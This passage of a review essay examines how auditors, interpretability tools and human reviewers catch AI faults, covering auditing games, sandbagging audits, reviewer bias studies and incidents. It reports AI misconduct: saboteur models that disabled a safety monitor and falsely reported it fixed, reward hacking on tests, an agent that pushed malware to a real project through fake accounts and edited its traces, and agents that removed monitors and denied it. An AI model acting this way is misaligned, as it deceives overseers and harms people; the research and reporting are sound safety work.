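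They did help with particular behaviours. One group of targets expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these targets, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias showed. For the same target, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 investigations with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

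These success rates are hit rates with no matching false-alarm rates, because every target had a planted behaviour. The scoring also did not penalise the agent for getting nine guesses out of ten wrong. An investigator who saw hidden faults in every model would do well on this test but would be bad at deciding which models are safe to release.

### Evidence surfaced and evidence used

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They told a judging model what the hidden behaviour was and had it check each tool's output for strong evidence of that behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not improve the agent's investigations. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it.

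Plain text completion was useful, but the agent never used it in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it. When the agent could prefill the target's responses, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped by choosing varied prompts for the agent.

Other tools drew agents away from productive questions. One provided summaries of conversations run by Petri, a program that tests models in many invented scenarios. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them asked about ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. The summaries helped them identify models that give in to mistaken users (41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17), but they identified fewer models with a hidden concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, compared with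 60). Steering towards honesty did more harm, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

Finally, the agent could have the right evidence and not see what it meant. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The judging model knew the fault, so it only had to check whether the clue fit, which is much easier than working out the fault from the clue.

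### What carries over to people

A tool's output limits what any investigator can find. Neither a person nor an agent can find the fault from a list of features that contains nothing related to it. A ready-made summary probably also draws people's attention as well as agents', since the developers studied by Tufano and colleagues searched less outside the places an AI review had mentioned.

The success rates and the ranking of tools are less likely to carry over to human reviewers. Anthropic notes that its agents had trouble keeping track of a long investigation in ways that a person would not. People might also be better at deciding when to use a tool. But a large batch from a scaffolded tool contains 100 replies of up to 128 tokens each, which can exceed 9,000 words. An agent can take that in at once, while a person would need more than half an hour to read it.

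*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that people can also fail to use good evidence. *Sandbagging* means concealing an ability during a test. A team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging. They flagged one of the two but also flagged the other three models, so they judged only one model correctly. They wrote that they were confident that only one model should be deployed, and that model was the sandbagger they had missed.

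The team also had probes trained to detect deception, which correctly pointed to sandbagging in one model. Relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better verdicts, but the team found the results hard to interpret and check, and gave more weight to reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Their distrust was reasonable, because the probes also raised false alarms over harmless habits in the models' writing.

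In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. They found the sandbagger they had missed when its test scores rose sharply after training on a single correct answer. They also cleared one of the innocent models. However, they withdrew their correct suspicion of the other sandbagger, so they again identified only one of the two, with two false alarms instead of three. Two sandbaggers are too few to estimate a hit rate, but the exercise shows why a game needs innocent models. Without them, the team's suspicion of nearly every model in the first phase would have looked like moderate success.

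### One investigation from first clue to conclusion

An investigation by one person went much better. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work. Two other versions were benign. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to judge all five without knowing which were which.

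Bowman began with material from an automated auditor that had tested the models in about 2,100 conversations. The material included an overall report and each model's average scores on qualities such as misaligned behaviour. Both showed clear signs of a problem with one saboteur. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, this model had emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns, so the monitor could no longer detect anything, and then reported that the service was fixed.

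The overall report did not flag the other two saboteurs, and their average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. The sabotage had almost always shown up in the summaries and scores for individual conversations, but it was lost when the program combined them. If ten conversations out of 2,100 score 10 for misbehaviour instead of 2, the average rises by only 10 × 8 / 2,100, or about 0.04. All five models also misbehaved in ordinary, erratic ways, which could hide such a small rise.

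Bowman therefore read the conversations with the highest scores. A score for bizarre behaviour was especially useful. In one conversation, an employee claimed emergency authority and ordered one of the two remaining saboteurs to release another AI model outside the company. The saboteur searched the company's policies, found no such authority and refused. An action log would have shown a model doing the right thing. In its reasoning text, however, the saboteur wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and considered that refusing might win it trust and more freedom for sabotage later.

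A benign model, while acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report that looked much like sabotage. Bowman looked for more examples but could not substantiate any. There were several for the saboteurs, mostly in programming tasks. Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model, so all five verdicts were correct.

Someone guessing at random would get all five right one time in 32, so the result is encouraging but not strong proof that the method works. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they did, and they sometimes sabotaged programming tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave Bowman more chances to catch them. Even so, Bowman missed some evidence. Given the words "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to insert security flaws.

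Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the automated auditor still needed a person. It would have caught all three saboteurs on its own if the benign models had behaved as well as the public version of Claude, because the saboteurs' averages would then have stood out from the benign models' averages.

### How the training of a fault affects the result

The way researchers plant a fault can matter more than the choice of tool. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained half the target models to imitate conversations in which an assistant showed the planted behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing an assistant with that behaviour. Before any training against confessing, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations in response to about 9%. The researchers then discouraged confessions by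 having the models either imitate answers with the confession removed or learn from both those answers and confessions marked as examples to avoid. The second method made the fault harder to find.

Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group, models trained on documents and then trained to imitate cleaned answers. It succeeded in 22.2% of investigations of the hardest group, models trained on conversations and also on examples of confessions to avoid. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

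Text completion's lead also came mostly from the targets trained on documents. The scaffolded version succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of investigations in the two groups of these targets. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% in the other two groups. Text completion seems to work well on models that learned their behaviour from raw text.

The effect of tools that use internal activity also depends on the group of models being audited. In the easiest group, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In the two groups trained on examples of confessions to avoid, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. A developer who tested the tools only on the easiest group would have concluded that they help.

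Stronger faults are also easier to notice, so a fair comparison needs models that show the same behaviour equally often. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 models with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. The tools' success still varied widely with the training method, and the method that made a quirk easiest to find differed between quirks. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

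The quirks became much harder to find after *distillation*, in which a fresh model of a different design learns to imitate the answers of a model that has the quirk. Investigators with activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases in the original models and 16.3% in the imitators, although the imitators showed it about as often. This may be because the original models were trained on unnatural texts that concentrated on the quirk, which left traces for the tools to detect, while the imitators were trained on answers in which the quirk appeared only among ordinary material.

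Quirks were also usually hard to find when the researchers introduced them during one of the model's normal training stages. Real faults probably arise more like this than through brief training on one subject, so many auditing games may overstate how well the tools work. But these models were very small and their quirks were harmless, and nobody knows which method best imitates a dangerous fault in a large model.

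### Scoring explanations by prediction

Researchers can avoid planting a fault by studying odd behaviour that a model already has, but then nobody knows the true cause in advance. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. Researchers can check the prediction by changing the prompt.

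One of their examples concerns a function called randomNum(max, min). It multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. When asked to explain the program, the model Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, for example by giving 9 as the upper limit. The names "max" and "min" may have misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

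An AI agent found thousands of such behaviours, most of them in real conversations, and ran five to 15 experiments on each. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. Another AI model, the *predictor*, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use a tool that reads the target's internal activity.

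The score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Like d′, it measures sensitivity and does not depend on where the predictor sets its threshold. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory,

d′ = √2 × z(score).

The table gives the scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes the internal activity at a chosen word in ordinary sentences.

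| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score. For Claude and GPT-5.5, d′ was about 1.3 with or without a tool. The natural-language autoencoder lowered Gemini's d′ from about 1.2 to 0.6.

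The tools did change Claude's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, it got fewer of the true claims right (63%, down from 73%) and more of the false ones (81%, up from 74%). By these figures, its ability to tell true claims from false ones changed little (d′ was about 1.3 before and 1.2 after), so the autoencoder's descriptions mainly made it more inclined to say that an edit would have no effect. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they presented one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

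In one case, the descriptions made the predictor less accurate. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". The user had not mentioned that channel, and its name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions at that name referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity, and it lowered its estimate of the chance that changing the default would matter, from 56% to 32%. Changing the default did stop Gemma from choosing the channel.

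Nobody trained these behaviours into the models for a test, so this work answers part of the objection that planted faults are artificial. It also suggests why the same kinds of tools did better in auditing games. Narrow training can make a model's internal activity contain a subject that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for what doesn't belong. When a natural behaviour depends on something in the prompt, the investigator can already see the cause but has to work out which of many details it is.

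Defenders might reply that the tools are mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which someone can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among each model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

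The objection still has some force. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the researchers kept only those with a fairly clear cause that an edit to the prompt could reveal. Anyone able to run the model could have tried the same edit without an interpretability tool. Developers use these tools mostly where no such experiment is possible, for example to judge whether a model knew it was concealing something. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools can provide valuable evidence in these cases, but they advise treating claims about causes as only suggestive. They also recommend separating what a tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the conversation alone.

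## Experiments on review procedures

Samuel Bowman caught two of the saboteurs in Anthropic's test by reading the highest-scoring conversations instead of relying on the averages. Anyone could have opened the same transcripts, so his procedure made the difference. Organisations also set procedures for their reviewers, such as when reviewers see the AI's answer and which outputs they get. Experimenters have varied these procedures while keeping the reviewed material the same.

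### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see a suggestion first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. A review procedure can counter this by having reviewers form their own view first. In an experiment in *To Trust or to Think*, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers and gave reasons, but it picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

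Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others used one of three procedures that the researchers call *cognitive forcing*. They answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
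| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing procedures reduced overreliance, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, the averages imply how well people did on those:

0.75 × accuracy when the AI was right + 0.25 × 8% = 56%, so accuracy when the AI was right was 72%.

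The same calculation gives about 67% for the forcing procedures. People seem to have rejected more good advice along with the bad, although the researchers did not test this difference separately. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, the forcing procedures would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. At an error rate of roughly one in five, they would leave overall accuracy unchanged. An organisation might still want them if accepting a wrong answer did much more damage than rejecting a right one.

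The results of the three procedures did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting. However, a 30-second wait adds more than eight hours to 1,000 reviews, while a button adds almost no time.

Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked the procedures, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants rated the procedures as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their wish to use the system frequently was not significantly lower (3.62 compared with 3.78). The psychologist Giuseppe Riva, quoted in the article, expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate such obstacles and ordinary consumers to abandon products that have them.

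The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy it more got the whole task right, including the replacement, 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. People who enjoy it less did so 6% of the time with forcing and 3% without, which is not a significant difference. Both groups improved by a similar amount at naming the ingredient.

In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke point out that reviewers who answer before seeing the AI's finished analysis still have to make sense of it afterwards, and may be anchored to their own answer instead of the AI's. They discuss systems that join in earlier, by asking the reviewer questions or presenting evidence for and against several possibilities, much like the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues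 tested. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

### Labels that move towards the model's

Anchoring may be harder to notice when a question has several defensible answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment on such a task, with 410 annotators and preregistered hypotheses. In the main part, people read 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination and attached labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people judged each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some worked without AI help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as text below the quote, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted in the form.

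The majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed when they worked without suggestions, and 81–87% when they saw them, depending on how the suggestions were presented. All five people chose 8% of the model's labels without suggestions and 38% when the form highlighted them.

The suggestions did not save time, although the researchers had predicted they would. People spent 54 seconds on a quote alone and 66–79 seconds with GPT-4's help. Some of the extra time went on rating how useful the suggestions were, so the help itself may not have slowed them down. People with suggestions were nevertheless more confident in their answers.

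Nobody knows the right labels for these quotes, so the experiment provides no hit rates, and some of the changes in labeling may have been improvements. The changes could still alter a study's conclusions. People working alone found 4 quotes in which speakers had based their decision about vaccination on data, while people with GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

The changes also made the model look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the right labels and adds fewer wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A company that judges its AI by how often reviewers agree with it could therefore report a large improvement in a model that had not changed. To avoid this, some reviewers have to label a sample without seeing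 the AI's answers. The experiment had no group that answered first and saw the suggestions later, so it doesn't show how much of the shift that order would prevent.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Reviewers also adapt to how often they find something. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that professional training does not remove the problem.

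People reviewing a reliable AI are in the same position as people searching for rare tools. So are people approving an agent's actions when nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose the miss rates from the tool search applied to 1,000 AI outputs. If half were wrong, reviewers would miss 35 of the 500 errors. If 1% were wrong, they would miss 3 of the 10. Far fewer errors would remain with the better AI, but reviewers would catch 70% of its errors instead of 93%. An organisation that tests its reviewers on a batch full of errors will therefore overestimate how well they do in everyday work.

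In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar search experiment and also reported false alarms, so their results show what changed. The last two columns are calculated from their group averages.

| Pictures with a tool | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.70% | 3.7 | +0.6 |
| 2% | 69% | 0.06% | 3.7 | +1.4 |

Sensitivity (d′) stayed the same, but people became more reluctant to report a tool. This is reasonable if the goal is to get as many verdicts right as possible, because almost every picture is harmless, but it is bad if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. People also search less thoroughly as targets become rarer, looking at fewer objects in each picture, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

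In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, half of the 20 participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They missed 10% of the rare tools, while those without the key missed 31%. The participants with the key had often noticed the tool just as they pressed the button for "absent". Answers took less than three seconds on average, so someone who spends ten minutes on a contract is unlikely to make many errors of this kind. An undo button might still help people who approve outputs in quick succession.

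A particular kind of error can also be rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screen baggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who regularly corrects an AI's date formats may still overlook a rare invented source.

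Adding reviewers doesn't always help, because rarity biases them all in the same direction. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells, called blasts, in pictures of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were blasts, a student missed 51.1% of them on average. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

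p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is less than p whenever p is below one half. In line with this, the majority vote of seven students missed a larger share of the blasts than a single student did.

### Planting known errors

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require in airport security. Real threats are rare, so the system makes screeners see threats more often by inserting the image of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictitious. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take further training.

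An organisation can test reviewers of AI outputs the same way. If it plants 40 errors and a reviewer catches 30, the estimated hit rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%. If the same reviewer also flags 30 real errors, the best estimate is that there were 30 / 0.75 = 40 real errors and the reviewer missed 10. Without the planted errors, the organisation would have no estimate of how many were missed. But if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the reviewer will seem better than they are.

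Planted targets can also raise the hit rate. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the displays. In one part of the experiment, they added 50 extra displays that included a T and told participants afterwards where it was. Participants then found more of the ordinary Ts, and false alarms stayed very rare.

The benefit did not extend to other targets. When participants had to look for both T and O but the researchers planted only one, participants became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggests why. With planted targets, people did not look at significantly more items before giving up (16.8 compared with 16.5), but they more often looked first at items that resembled the planted letter. If an organisation plants only invented citations, its reviewers may get better at catching these but no better at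 catching faulty arithmetic, or the errors nobody has thought to plant, which are often the most worrying.

Epping and colleagues tested planted items in paid work, on a platform where people compete to label medical images. The 290 users looked for blasts. A third of the images they saw were planted ones with known answers, and users learned after each of these whether they had been right. Blasts made up 20% of the unplanted images. Among the planted images, they made up 20% for some users and 50% for others. Users who saw more blasts among the planted images missed fewer blasts in the unplanted ones but raised more false alarms, so planting had at least partly changed their response bias.

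The false alarms also appear in other research. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group had tried, including forced delays and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people detect more of the rare ones, but they also caused more false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, perhaps because a T is hard to mistake for an L once someone looks at it. AI outputs are usually more ambiguous than these letters. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

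Planted items have a further use that does not depend on changing how people look. Epping and colleagues asked some users for the probability that a cell was a blast instead of a yes or no, and then corrected the answers with

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β,

where p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. The images with known answers determine α and β. In one set of answers, for example, cells to which the group gave a probability of about 35% turned out to be blasts roughly 75% of the time. With α = 1 and β = 1.7, the formula turns 35% into 75%. When only 20% of the planted images were blasts, the majority of nine users answering yes or no missed 28% of the real blasts. Averaging nine probabilities and correcting both the individual answers and the average reduced this to about 9%, with false alarms at around 3%. The users had evidently noticed something in many of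 the cells that a yes-or-no answer would have recorded as harmless.

Planting errors creates extra work, however. If 50 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, an organisation has to add more than 1,000 planted errors to raise the error rate to one in ten, then remove them all before releasing the outputs.

### AI-written critiques and debates

An organisation can also have another AI point out errors to reviewers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write critiques of summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. The critiques also helped people find flaws that human writers had deliberately introduced to mislead readers.

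McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the method to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, and in 63% of cases judges preferred its critiques of naturally occurring errors to critiques written by people. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer false alarms. The developers studied by Tufano and colleagues did less to remove false alarms, since they kept most of the problems that GPT-4 had raised.

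A critique presents only one side, and a reviewer may not be able to tell a real bug from an invented one. In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

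This seems to contradict the finding by Wen and colleagues that models learned to defend wrong answers more convincingly. The results probably differ because in a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can expose an invented claim. The debaters could also use quotations that a program had checked against the text, and one of them always had the correct answer. Someone reviewing a new AI output has no guarantee that either model is right, and two models with the same blind spot would not expose each other's error.

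Newer models have made it harder for people to improve on the model's answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested two kinds of help on questions about which GPT-5-mini was least confident. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. They also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Unlike a debate, this display had no opponent to argue against the first answer.

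In the second kind of help, the model divided each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories but lowered it by about 42 points on difficult science questions. It did not help people detect deception. In conversations about gardening, for example, the model had produced sub-questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so even careful answers could not have exposed the deception. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have gained more from either method.

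### Filters that choose what people see

No organisation can have people read millions of outputs, so many use a program to select the suspicious ones. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs, of which 50 are bad. A filter passes on 80% of the bad outputs and 2% of the good ones, so the reviewer receives 40 bad outputs and 199 good ones. If the reviewer catches 75% of the bad outputs that arrive, the result is

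50 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 30 caught.

Of 50 bad outputs, 40 reach the reviewer, who catches 30 and accepts 10. The 10 that never reach the reviewer also get through, for a total of 20. The reviewer's hit rate is therefore 75%, but the whole procedure's is only 60%. Even a perfect reviewer could catch only 40 of the 50.

The filter still has large advantages. It cuts the reading from 10,000 outputs to 239 and raises the share of bad ones from 1 in 200 to 1 in 6, which should counteract reviewers' tendency to miss rare errors. A reviewer who read all 10,000 would do better only if they caught more than 60% of the bad outputs, and they might not because errors are so rare in the full set.

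The ten bad outputs that the filter held back are hard to find because they are mixed in with 9,751 good ones. A reviewer who also checked 500 of these outputs at random, with the same hit rate of 75%, would have about a one-in-three chance of catching any of the ten. Planted errors can measure the whole procedure only if someone inserts them before the filter, because errors that go straight to the reviewer can't be used to measure what the filter misses.

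The amount of human review needed depends heavily on the signal that the filter uses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes *READY*, a method that measures how much human review a system needs to reach a given reliability. Two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same target of 76%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases.

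Using a model's own confidence to choose which questions go to people can fail where people are most needed. Xu and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini's confidence to decide which of 952 questions to leave to people. Accuracy rose from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this study. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect selection would have raised accuracy to about 78%. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so a filter based on it would have sent people an essentially random selection.

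*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses a simulation of food-assistance payments in the United States to compare two review procedures. One checks only the cases that an AI flags, while the combined procedure also gives some unflagged cases an ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors by checking flagged cases alone, and 25 met it with the combined procedure. When the AI flagged all of these errors, the numbers rose to 21 and 27. The combined procedure therefore depends less on how many errors the AI flags. However, it gives flagged cases no second review, so any error that the first reviewer fails to correct remains.

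## Accidents, incidents and records from working systems

Unlike experimenters, people who run a power station, a hospital or a software project often learn of an error only afterwards, if at all. Accidents and everyday records are therefore harder to interpret than experiments, but they involve people doing their jobs with real workloads and consequences.

### The lamp at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened as designed to lower the pressure in a reactor's cooling system, then stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators believed the valve had closed because a lamp in the control room seemed to show that it had. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the lamp showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The commission also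 found that the lamp had been added after the valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier.

The lamp displayed a *command*, the signal to close, and the operators took it to display a *state*, the valve's actual position. Once the signal has gone out, such a lamp looks the same whether the valve closes or sticks:

P(lamp shows "close" | valve closed) = P(lamp shows "close" | valve stuck open) = 1.

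Suppose the valve sticks one time in 50. An operator who sees the lamp should still put the chance of an open valve at 2%, the same as before looking. Someone who relied on the lamp alone to tell closed valves from stuck ones would have a d′ of 0. The lamp can help detect a different fault, in which the signal was never sent. The operators needed a sensor on the valve to learn its position.

Action logs can cause the same confusion. The entry "deleted the old backups" may record only that an agent gave the instruction. Listing the folder's contents afterwards shows whether the files are gone. The pizza agent's log misled a participant in a similar way by listing three items when the cart held two.

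The operators could have used other instruments to correct their mistake, but did not heed them. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, several instruments went off scale, and the alarm printer ran more than an hour behind. Two other lamps correctly showed that valves on the emergency water lines were closed when they should have been open, but an operator missed both. One of the lamps was behind a yellow maintenance tag.

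The lamp was only part of the cause. The operators were used to keeping the water in one tank at a set level and feared that the system was filling up, so they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that if they had left it running, the reactor's core would have escaped damage even with the valve open. The emergency procedure was also inadequate, because it did not state that water would keep escaping until someone closed a backup valve.

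A similar valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, where operators also wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. The plant was running at only 9% of full power, operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the incident had no serious consequences. A study of only major accidents would miss cases like this one. Investigators can work out how people came to misread a display, but not how often they misread it or how much of the damage the display caused.

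### A student, a maintainer and an AI agent

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set agents a security exercise on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to prevent misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, discloses that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 proposed a harmful change to an open-source program unrelated to the exercise.

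The program was on GitHub, a website where anyone can propose a change to a project and its maintainer decides whether to accept it. According to AISI's summary, a human maintainer caught the harmful code. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story, adds that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, had noticed the malware and posted a warning. He had been looking for projects to improve his chances of an internship.

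The proposed code made Demir suspicious, but the account that had proposed it insisted that it was harmless, and a second account agreed. Demir recalled that their detailed explanations "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". The agent was writing under both names, so their agreement was not evidence that the code was harmless.

Demir then ran the code in an isolated environment, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). This gave him evidence of what the code did that didn't depend on anyone's description of it. Anthropic's chatbot Claude also helped him evaluate the code. A chatbot can be wrong, and Claude was made by the same company as the model he was unknowingly arguing with. Neither news report establishes whether the test run or the chatbot did more to settle his doubts.

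Meanwhile, the agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anyone who first examined the proposal after that would have found less to object to, but Demir's warning described the original contents. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons". It is unclear whether the maintainer would have found the malware without the warning, because Reuters could not reach them.

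AISI's staff had records of what the agents were doing, but no monitoring designed to check each run as it happened. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert analysis. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run.

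The records did not fully show whether the agent knew that its targets were real. The Hacker News reports in *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) that AISI had only summaries of the model's reasoning, which may not match what the model was considering. In August AISI described the evidence as mixed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that, after further analysis in October, AISI and Anthropic said the agent had kept going even after it was told that its targets were real.

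Agents can also interfere with the tools people use to monitor them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had suppressed security alerts during a coding task and that another had removed a safety monitor and then wrongly denied doing so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from the July incident, but it warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance. The case shows that an alert outsider can stop a harmful change, even against determined opposition, but not how often this happens. The public learned of this attempt because AISI's monitoring caught it, but a maintainer who accepts well-hidden malware may never find out.

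### Drug alerts that doctors override

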